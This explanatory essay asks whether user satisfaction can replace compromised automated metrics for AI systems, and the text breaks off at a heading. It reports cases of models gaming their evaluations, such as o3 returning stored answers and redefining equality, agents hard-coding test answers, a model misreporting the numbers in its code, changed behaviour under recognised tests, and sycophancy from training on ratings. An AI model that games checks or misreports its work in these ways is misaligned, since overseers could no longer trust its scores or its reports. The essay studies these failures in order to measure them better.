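# User satisfaction as a fallback measure when automated metrics are compromised

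## Compromised metrics and the case for asking users instead

An automated metric is a score that a program computes without a person judging the output. Examples include the share of benchmark problems that an AI model solves and the share of a program's tests that pass after a change. Developers like such scores because they are inexpensive and repeatable, so a team can score a new version of a product overnight and compare it with last month's. The score stands in for a goal, such as software that works, and a metric that no longer tracks that goal is compromised.

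Developers whose automated metrics are compromised often turn to the people who use the system. User satisfaction is how favourably those people judge it, as stated in ratings and surveys or shown by their behaviour, such as keeping the code an assistant wrote. Asking users seems natural because the product exists for them, but satisfaction usually reaches the developer as a number too, and a developer can optimise for that number as hard as for the old one. Whether the switch helps depends a good deal on how the metric failed and what the developer does with the users' answers.

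### How a benchmark produces a score

Evaluations of AI models pair tasks chosen to resemble real work with grading functions that score the results automatically. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that a grading function has to capture what the evaluator meant and withstand a model that finds loopholes. Loopholes are harder to guard against with agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, because an agent that can run code or browse the internet has many more ways to bypass a task.

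SWE-bench, a test of programming ability from 2023, is a typical case. Each problem comes from a resolved bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the request and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. The change is then run against tests the model doesn't see, including some that failed before the human fix and others that already passed. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified, which developers then widely used to report progress. No person reads the model's code, so faults that the tests don't check for don't affect the score.

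### Gaming

A system games a metric when it raises the score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score is used in training, and many also use the term for cheating on evaluations.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives clear examples from tests of OpenAI's o3. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on long tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. The scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already computed. Instead of doing the computation, o3's program searched the running process for that stored answer and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation that the timing relied on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. On another task, o3 redefined the equality operator so that any comparison with the right answer came out true.

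The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the set-up. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one suite of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second suite, perhaps because the model could read the entire scoring function. Misunderstanding does not explain all of it, since METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them.

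By June 2026, gaming had made one of the field's best-known measurements nearly meaningless for a new model. METR reports a "time horizon" for each model, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a 50% success rate. METR (2026) got three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave about 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

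The behaviour occurs in models from more than one developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it on some of its cybersecurity tasks. The rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI staff read transcripts so that successful cheating does not inflate the results they publish, so its automated scores already depend on people checking the work.

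### Leakage

A benchmark leaks when its questions or answers end up in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally with SWE-bench, because its problems come from public code, which developers also use to train models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned a benchmark it had helped create. The best published result had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. To test for leakage, it used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns per problem. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the task. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number.

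OpenAI also audited 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the rest. Many of the faulty tests required details the task never mentioned. One imported a function by a specific name, so any correct solution that used a different name failed.

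The two defects make each other worse. A test that requires a name the task never mentions fails a model that solved the problem honestly and passes one that remembers the original fix. OpenAI saw this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the project's release notes, where the required parameter appears. A rising score then reflects exposure to the benchmark as much as skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another automated benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which the same probing found rarer and milder leaks. It also pointed to GDPval, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. Part of OpenAI's remedy was therefore human judgement, though from reviewers rather than users.

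### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. The model may mention this awareness in its output or reasoning, or it may be visible only in the model's internal activity. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one pre-release test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the same figure. Evaluators can't rely on a model to disclose its awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions.

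A model's awareness that it is being tested damages a metric only if the model acts on it, and the evidence that models do so is weaker than the evidence that they are aware. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic reported internal signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

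Two experiments from November 2026 examined what happens when a model is told it is being evaluated, and their results seem at first to disagree. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task built to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days and used a single environment, very tentative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation was for substantially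 raised its success rate when the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it when the purpose was wrong.

The results may be compatible, since peralice's line also revealed part of the purpose. More surprisingly, Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use. A model that recognises or misreads a test can therefore make the score too low as well as too high, so a developer can't correct the problem by lowering every score.

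### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. This is known as Goodhart's law, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a version of it for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Let $r$ be the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and $\hat{r}$ the proxy that the designer manages to write down. Write $\pi^*_r$ for the best way of behaving under $r$, $\pi^*_{\hat{r}}$ for the best way under the proxy, and $J_r$ for the true reward that a way of behaving can expect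 to earn. The proxy is misspecified if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat{r}}) < J_r(\pi^*_r),$$

that is, if a system that does perfectly by the proxy does worse by the true standard than it could have. Their example is traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy for traffic flow, but cars trained to maximise it may block the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway fast and everyone else off it. The definition concerns what happens at the optimum. A proxy can agree with the goal across all ordinary driving and still qualify as misspecified, because nobody finds the on-ramp trick until something searches for it.

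Goodhart's law explains gaming better than it explains leakage, which can happen even when no one is trying to raise the score. If a benchmark leaked, replacing it with a new, private one may be enough. But if a system learned to exploit a metric because training rewarded high scores, training will also push it to exploit any measure that replaces that metric as the reward, including users' opinions.

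### Four kinds of human judgement

"Asking the users" can mean quite different things. The table separates four kinds of judgement, using a coding assistant as the example.

| Kind of judgement | What the developer records | With a coding assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference data | Which of two or more responses a person chose | A programmer sees two versions of a function and picks one |
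| Live user feedback | Signals from people using the deployed product | Thumbs up, emoji reactions, complaints, edits that the user keeps |
| User study | Opinions and results from people doing set tasks | Forty programmers fix the same bugs; researchers time them, check the fixes and ask how it went |
| Qualitative feedback | Judgements in words | An interview, a written complaint, an expert tester's impressions |

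The methods also differ in who gives the feedback. Much preference data comes from annotators, whom developers pay to judge outputs and who will never have to use or maintain the code. Users have a stake in the answer, but they also have deadlines and may press thumbs up before running anything. In user studies, researchers record both what participants achieved and what they thought of it, so they can detect a gap between the two. Live feedback comes from real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise, which is a serious advantage given Hsu and Arnesen's result. Annotation sessions and user studies are staged, so the model may recognise them as tests.

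### Measures and targets

A judgement is a measure when it only informs a decision, and it becomes a target when a developer trains a system or pays a person to raise it. For example, thumbs-up ratings are a measure when a team reads last week's ratings to decide which complaint to investigate, but they become a target if the team also feeds them into training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main way AI developers turn human judgements into training targets. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a second model, called a reward model, that predicts their choices by giving each response a score $r$. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks response A over response B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means that A wins about 73%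 of the time, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. The developer then trains the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The formula doesn't account for why annotators chose a response, so if they tend to pick longer answers because these look thorough, the reward model gives higher scores for length. Once built, the reward model scores new responses without anyone looking at them, which makes it an automated metric too. A developer who replaces a gamed benchmark with RLHF is therefore still relying on an automated metric, though one built from people's opinions.

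METR draws a similar distinction for the detection of cheating. Suppose a monitoring program flags runs in which a model appears to have exploited the scoring code. The developer can penalise the model for every flag, which teaches it to avoid cheating but also to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Or the developer can use the flags to find and fix the flaw in the scoring code. METR considers the second approach more robust but more difficult, and recommends it. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR similarly credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training would push the model to conceal its intentions.

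Choosing between versions of a product by user rating can have much the same effect as training on the ratings, though a weaker one. Suppose a team never trains on ratings but builds 20 versions of its product and ships the one rated highest. If all 20 were equally good and their ratings differed only by normally distributed random error, the winner's rating would be, on average, almost 1.9 standard deviations above its true value. If some versions rate well because they flatter people, choosing the highest-rated version also favors flattery.

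### The argument for the fallback

The case for turning to users when a metric fails needs four things to be true:

1. The metric no longer tracks the goal.
2. Users can perceive what the goal is about.
3. Users' errors differ from the metric's errors.
4. Users' judgement stays reliable once decisions depend on it.

The examples above make the first premise easy to accept in particular cases, but it supports less than it seems to, because a metric that is bad in one respect may be repairable. METR still had other benchmark results and the long-term trend for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used them to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Human judgement can also be used to repair a metric instead of replacing it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designer's flawed proxy reward and learn a correction to add to it. They train a system on the current reward, collect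 preferences between its behaviour and that of a safe reference system, and adjust the reward, mainly by lowering it where the proxy was too high. On a set of benchmarks built around reward hacking, this took substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. However, the preferences came from the Bradley–Terry formula, not from people, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with judges whom a system can flatter or mislead.

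Whether the second premise holds depends on the goal. Users are the best judges of whether an assistant understood their request or is pleasant to work with, but not of whether its code leaks passwords. In 2025, METR thought much of o3's cheating would be easy to spot, because the resulting programs usually failed in ways that someone would notice by glancing at the code or trying it out, but some cases took familiarity with the task and careful reading. With newer models, more cases may be that hard to spot. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's own account was convincing enough to make the grader look faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code. A researcher looking for cheating nearly missed this, and an ordinary user with a working demo has less reason to look.

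### When tests and users miss the same things

The third premise gets the least attention, but a simple example shows how much it matters. Suppose automated tests miss 10% of a coding assistant's bad outputs and users miss 20%. If the misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, of the bad outputs get past both. But if the bad outputs that the tests miss also tend to be harder for users to catch, so that users miss 80% of them, then 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%, get past both.

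| Of 1,000 bad outputs | Independent misses | Users miss 80% of what tests miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and users both catch | 720 | 780 |
| Only the tests catch | 180 | 120 |
| Only users catch | 80 | 20 |
| Neither catches | 20 | 80 |

Users miss 200 of the 1,000 bad outputs in both columns, so a developer who measured their miss rate on a random sample of bad outputs would get the same 20% either way and couldn't tell which column applied. The relevant figure is the users' miss rate on bad outputs that have already passed the tests. In the right-hand column, the correlation between user misses and test misses is 0.5, which is plausible for two checks on the same code.

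Gaming makes this worse. Suppose training against the tests continues until the only bad outputs the assistant still produces are ones that pass. The tests are now useless for finding bad outputs, and the developer falls back on users. If the misses were independent, users still catch four bad outputs in five. In the other case they catch one in five, although their eyesight is no worse than before: the training has removed the failures that they were good at noticing. (The sum leaves out false alarms, the good outputs that a check wrongly rejects. OpenAI's audit suggests these can be common, and a developer who rejects whatever either check objects to will have more of them.)

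In software, there are reasons to expect some correlation between the faults that users miss and those that automated tests miss. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes cases of agents that hard-code the answers to the automated tests that check their work. A user who tries the obvious inputs may well try the same ones as the tests and see the right answers. Seeing that the tests passed probably also makes people less suspicious. Both users and tests can miss faults deep in the code, which is one reason to have experts read code that already passes. But users readily notice a misunderstood request or a clumsy interface, which a test suite may not cover at all. For faults like those, users' misses could overlap with the tests' even less than they would if the two were independent.

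Direct measurements of the overlap between users and tests would be stronger evidence than this reasoning, but there is some evidence about other pairs of checks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, compares several detection methods with one another and with human review. It reports that extra tests held back from the model improved detection only minimally, while a language model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. This is roughly what we would expect from the third premise, since more tests are likely to share the blind spots of the first ones.

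METR ran a smaller comparison on runs from an older Claude model. One method flagged suspiciously high scores and found three real cases of reward hacking, while the other had a language model read the transcripts and found four. Both methods found two of the same cases, so they found five in all. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice, multiplying the two catches, and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. The same calculation here gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, or one case that neither method found. Five cases are far too few to trust this estimate, which also assumes that the two methods miss cases independently. If they tend to miss the same runs, the true number is higher, and METR warns that it may have significantly undercounted.

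### When decisions depend on the answer

The fourth premise differs from the other three because the developer's own conduct can make it false. Users may be perceptive, and their errors may be independent of the tests' errors, when the developer first asks them. But once the ratings help decide which version ships, or are used in training, the system begins to change in whatever direction raises them. That could mean serving people better or only appearing to. METR expects any reinforcement learning to produce an analogue of test-hacking, in which the model learns to convince the judge that its response is good, even when no program computes the reward.

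In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after it became sycophantic. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down had likely contributed. A sycophantic model agrees with or praises users when it should correct them, and users who enjoy the praise have no reason to report a fault. Training on users' approval can create this problem, so checking the reliability of their judgments before training would not reveal it.

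## Whether satisfied users are better served

A developer who falls back on user satisfaction assumes that users can perceive what the developer cares about. But a single rating can reflect at least four things, any of which can happen without the others: the product was pleasant to use, the user believes it did the job well, it actually did the job well, or the user is better off months later for having used it. With a coding assistant, for example, a programmer might enjoy the afternoon, feel that the work went quickly, actually finish early with code that runs, and still find the code easy to change next year.

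Researchers in several fields have compared people's opinions with separate records of outcomes. The match ranges from fairly close to none, and most of the variation makes sense given what people could see when they gave their opinions.

### Usability tests

Usability research examines how well people can use software and other products. Its main method is the user study, in which the researcher usually records each participant's opinion of the product, whether they finish a task such as filing an expense report, how long it takes and how many errors they make. The international standard ISO 9241-11 divides usability into effectiveness (getting the right result), efficiency (getting it with little time or effort) and satisfaction. Because each participant supplies both an opinion and a result, the researcher can calculate the correlation between them, $r$, which is 0 when the two have no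 linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

In 1994 Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy gathered 113 comparisons from 57 published studies, each between two interfaces built for the same task. Performance and preference had a correlation of .44, and people preferred the interface they performed better with in about three quarters of the cases. Nielsen and Levy concluded that a designer who chose by users' opinions alone would have a reasonably good chance of success. But they also warned of many cases where "users prefer systems that are measurably worse for them" (quoted in Pittas, *"Usability Must Die"?*, 2002).

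In a 2000 study, Erik Frøkjær, Morten Hertzum and Kasper Hornbæk had 87 people solve 20 information-retrieval tasks about programming problems. They found a negligible correlation between how long people took and how good their solutions were. If even two objective measures can be so weakly related, a researcher can't assume that satisfaction is a substitute for either. They recommended measuring effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately unless evidence from the same domain shows that they are correlated.

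To settle the matter with more data, Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, asked the authors of 386 papers for their raw results and obtained 73 usable datasets. Satisfaction had a correlation of .164 with effectiveness and .196 with efficiency. These are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which here is 3% to 4%. Another way to read the number is to pick two participants at random and ask how often the more satisfied one also performed better. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the answer is

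$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

or about 55% for $r$ = .164. A coin would get 50%.

The relationship between satisfaction and performance is weak but usually positive. Hornbæk and Law found a positive correlation between satisfaction and effectiveness in 86% of the studies that measured both. In the studies with the most typical measures, the interfaces people preferred were about 20% faster than the others and had error rates of about 13%, compared with 18% for the others.

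Part of the gap between .164 and Nielsen and Levy's .44 probably comes from what each pair of researchers compared. Nielsen and Levy compared average scores for whole interfaces, whereas Hornbæk and Law calculated correlations for individual people and tasks wherever they could. Some people give everything high marks and some are quick at everything, and averaging over many people removes much of that noise. A team choosing between two versions of a product, with a decent number of users for each, is closer to Nielsen and Levy's situation, where the correlation was higher.

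Badly written questionnaires explain only a little of the weakness of the correlation. Hornbæk and Law found an average reliability of .736 for questionnaires that researchers had made up themselves, where reliability is how consistently a questionnaire's items measure the same thing. The usual correction, dividing the observed correlation of .164 by the square root of the reliability, raises it to .19.

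A few of the studies asked participants to judge their own performance. In six of them, participants' assessments of how well they had done had an average correlation of .22 with how well they had actually done. In five, judgements of speed had an average correlation of .30 with measured time. Neither figure differed significantly from zero, and Hornbæk and Law summarise this as a general lack of correlation, which seems too strong. Both figures are higher than the overall correlations for satisfaction, and five or six studies that disagree widely (one had a correlation of −.23 and another .80) can't establish whether people's judgements are correlated with their performance.

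### Asking straight after the task

The link between satisfaction and performance depends a good deal on when users are asked how satisfied they are. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, obtained data from 90 usability tests that companies and other organisations had run on products such as printers, websites and accounting software. Participants rated their satisfaction after each task in some tests, once at the end in others, and at both points in the rest. The table shows how strongly each kind of rating correlated with performance, using each participant's average results across tasks. It omits the signs of the correlations because more satisfied people performed better in every case.

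| Correlation of satisfaction with | Rated after each task | Rated once at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing tasks | .42 | .24 |
| Finishing quickly | .43 | .25 |
| Making few errors | .45 | .16 |

The two columns come from overlapping but different sets of tests, so some of the difference may lie in the products. But the timing of the ratings can explain most of it. Someone who has just failed to install a printer cartridge knows they failed, and the rating they give a moment later mostly reflects that. By the end of the session, they are rating a blend of ten tasks, the product's appearance and whatever they remember best.

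Half of the tasks took between 90 seconds and four and a half minutes, and most had an obvious end, such as a submitted report, so participants could usually tell whether they had succeeded. Even so, satisfaction left most of the variation in performance unexplained.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

A correlation also doesn't detect an overestimate that all participants share. It shows whether the more satisfied people did better than the less satisfied, and it would be the same if every participant overestimated their performance by half an hour. This may not matter to a developer choosing between two versions of a product, provided people overestimate both equally, but it matters a great deal to one deciding whether the product helps at all.

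METR measured this kind of error in a randomised trial of AI coding tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real work they intended to do, mostly bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each item would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each item to be done with or without AI. This order matters because a developer who already has AI might split the work into smaller pieces or choose different work, which could increase the number of finished tasks without making anyone more productive.

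The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were near the frontier at the time. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. AI had increased their time by 19%.

With 16 developers, the estimate of the slowdown is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could be close to zero. It is more certain that the developers misjudged the effect, because even if AI added only 2% to their time, their own estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

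The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one, and their forecasts had correlations of about .6 with how long the tasks took. Becker and colleagues used the developers' own records of the time spent on each task as the result, and checked some of them against screen recordings. The developers' reports of how long a task took were therefore usable, even though their estimates of how much time AI saved them were wrong. Estimating the time saved required a comparison that none of them had seen, because each task was done only once. Anyone who uses a product in ordinary life lacks the same comparison.

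People who hadn't used the tools in the study predicted the result less accurately than those who had. METR asked economists and machine-learning researchers for predictions, and they expected AI to cut the time by 39% and 38%, respectively.

The recordings suggest why the tools might have felt fast. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. One said the work "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that they did so only because they wrongly believed it made them faster. If the tool made the work easier, it may have been worth having even if the work took somewhat longer. A company that looked only at retention would have judged the product a success, and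 that might have been correct if the goal was to make the work more pleasant.

The result is specific to people who knew their code unusually well and worked on projects that averaged more than a million lines and had strict review. Becker and colleagues say the findings are compatible with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. The models used are also long out of date.

### What happened when METR tried again

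METR (2026) started a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut the time per task by an estimated 18% among the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks a real speed-up is likely and that the experiment probably understates it.

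The reason it gives is that many developers had come to like the tools so much that they refused to take part in a study that would take AI away for half of their work. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore lost the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably added to the problem. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. The more satisfied users are, the harder it is to check their opinions against results in a randomised study, because fewer will agree to do without the product.

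METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, distinguishing the speed of their work from its value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That task goes much faster, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the researcher's work becomes only slightly more valuable. Respondents reported a median gain of 3 times in speed and, depending on the wording of the question, 1.4 to 2 times in value.

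Some evidence suggests that even the lower figures are too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Their estimates may have been more accurate, or they may have overcorrected, and METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also a problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

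Self-reports did move in the same direction as METR's experiments, though. Respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. A developer might therefore trust users about whether a tool is improving but doubt their estimates of how much it helps. METR still recommends surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that would otherwise be too hard to study, but it suggests prioritizing managers or people who study productivity over the workers themselves.

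### Satisfied patients

Medical researchers have surveyed patients for longer, and they can compare the answers with deaths, which nobody can misreport. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of American adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Patients said how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the answers into one score, divided patients into four groups by satisfaction and followed their treatment over the next year. They also had data on deaths for 36,428 of the patients, covering an average of 3.9 years.

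The most satisfied quarter of patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, 8.8% higher medical spending and a 26% higher risk of dying (confidence interval 5% to 53%) than the least satisfied quarter. These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, chronic illness, self-rated health and earlier use of care.

Fenton and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, doctors often agree, and the patients leave happier. Some of the extra treatment causes harm. Patients can easily tell whether their doctor agreed to a scan, but hardly ever whether it was necessary.

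In the study by Fenton and colleagues, the most satisfied patients had a higher risk of death even though they reported better health than the others. This extra risk rose to 44% when the researchers excluded people with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases. These results count against the simple explanation that sick people rely on their doctors more, appreciate them more and die sooner, but they can't rule out differences in illness that the survey failed to record.

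The size of the effect is a reason for doubt. In a response quoted in the forum post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, Brenda Sirovich pointed out that the excess in deaths was far larger than the excess in hospital admissions or any other more immediate outcome. If too much treatment were killing satisfied patients, we would expect them to get much more of it, and 9% more spending doesn't look like enough.

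A 2015 analysis of the same survey by Xiao Xu and colleagues strengthens the doubt. They separated deaths that good medical care might have prevented from deaths that it could not have. Satisfaction was associated with the unpreventable deaths but not significantly with the preventable ones, which is close to the opposite of what harmful treatment would produce. More than half of patients had also moved to a different satisfaction group within a year, so a single rating is a weak basis for predicting death several years later.

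A 2013 review of 55 studies by Cathal Doyle and colleagues was more favourable to patients' judgement. It found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. That evidence is also mostly observational, and well-run hospitals may simply be good at both. The medical studies don't establish that pleasing patients harms them, but they make it hard to treat a satisfaction score as a measure of whether the treatment was right. Four of the five questions that Fenton and colleagues used were about how the doctor communicated, which patients can judge well.

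### Satisfied students

Researchers have come closer to a clean test with student ratings of university teachers. In 2010, Scott Carrell and James West published a study of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses, and all sections of a course share a syllabus and exams. Students must then take more advanced courses that build on the core ones. These rules remove the two usual difficulties, that keen students seek out certain teachers and that weak students drop the subject before anyone can see what they learned.

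Students gave higher ratings to professors whose sections did well in the current course, so the ratings did reflect something real. But professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did worse in the follow-on courses. Less experienced professors tended to produce better results at first and worse results later, perhaps because they taught closely to the exam while more experienced professors spent time on understanding that helped students later. Students fill in the ratings at the end of term, when they have seen their grade but can't yet know how they will do in the next course.

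Carrell and West studied one institution with unusual students, and their clearest results come from mathematics and science. There is much more data on whether ratings reflect learning within the same course, and it supports ratings less than Carrell and West's results did. The standard evidence used to be a 1981 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen, which put the correlation between ratings and learning at .43. It combined studies of courses with many sections, each taught by a different teacher, and a common final exam. Bob Uttl and colleagues reanalyzed this literature in 2017 and found that the high figure depended on very small studies. A study of eight sections will show a correlation of .4 or more about one time in six even when the true value is zero, and striking results are more likely to be published. When Uttl and colleagues allowed for this and included newer, larger studies, they found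 almost no relationship between ratings and learning.

The 1981 figure is almost the same as Nielsen and Levy's .44, and it had seemed credible for decades. Nielsen and Levy also relied on published studies, so their figure is open to the same doubt, though Sauro and Lewis's data from company archives suggests that the relationship is real in usability.

### Ratings and clicks on social media

In each of these fields, researchers compared satisfaction with a good measure of the outcome. A developer whose automated metric has failed has no such measure, and must compare satisfaction with whatever else is available. For social media companies, the usual alternative is engagement, meaning how much people click, reply, share and linger. Asking people what they think does rather well compared with measuring engagement.

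Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in early 2023. They collected posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm had selected for each participant, along with the newest posts from accounts the participant followed, and asked participants questions about them, including whether they wanted to see them. The algorithm, which chose posts largely by predicting engagement, showed more political posts expressing anger and hostility towards the other side than the newest-first feed did. Participants said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had chosen, so their engagement was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

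Participants did slightly prefer the algorithm's choices across posts of all kinds, so engagement had some value as a measure. It failed mainly on posts that can provoke reactions readers would rather not have. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by participants' stated preferences instead, anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking may also have favoured posts from people's own political side. Readers who want less abuse may also want less disagreement, and a rating can't separate the two. No one ran this feed for months to see how writers would adapt to it.

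Companies usually publish only part of what they learn from ranking with signals other than engagement, such as surveys about particular posts and assessments of quality. Tom Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop for researchers and platform employees, and in 2024 set out what the group knew about these signals. They accept that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back, which is why platforms do it. But they argue that engagement is often a poor guide to quality, and that giving weight to quality can keep more users in the long run, even if it reduces clicks at first. Part of their evidence comes from experiments inside companies, which outsiders can't easily check.

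A reader is well placed to say whether a single post was worth seeing. The whole post is on the screen, it has no hidden defect that will emerge later, and the answer depends largely on the reader's own preferences. But rating one post at a time doesn't let readers judge how months of such posts affect their mood or politics.

### When a rating is worth having

Satisfaction is a reasonable guide when users can see the result, see it before rating, and know enough to judge it. These conditions apply to a particular goal rather than a whole product, so the same thumbs up can be good evidence that one goal was met and almost no evidence that another was. For a coding assistant, the conditions apply roughly as follows.

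| What the developer wants to know | Can the user see it? | In time for the rating? | Can the user judge it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did it understand the request? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it save time? | Only half of the comparison | Yes | Poorly |
| Is the code secure? | Rarely | Often only after an attack | With expert knowledge |
| Will the code be easy to change? | Partly, by reading it | Often months later | With experience |

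Some of these answers depend on how the developer asks. Sauro and Lewis's data suggests asking after each task instead of at the end of the week. METR's trial suggests asking users how long a task took and using an experiment to make the comparison. A developer can also wait until users can see more of the result, but people forget, and a long delay makes it harder to tell which version of the product they are judging.

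Someone who can't recognise a vulnerability can't reliably judge whether code is secure, however the question is worded, and agreeable explanations can make that person more confident without making the code any safer. Sometimes the developer is also asking the wrong person, because the rating usually comes from the programmer who accepted the code, while the one who has to change it a year later may never have used the assistant.

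## Satisfaction scores as targets for people and companies

Participants in a usability test have little reason to misstate their opinions, and the researcher usually gains nothing if they are pleased. In business, a car dealer's bonus or an AI company's standing with investors, for example, can depend on the ratings. Goodhart's law applies to people who benefit from high ratings as much as to a system trained by reinforcement learning, and companies have been finding ways to raise satisfaction scores for much longer than AI models have.

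### The Net Promoter Score

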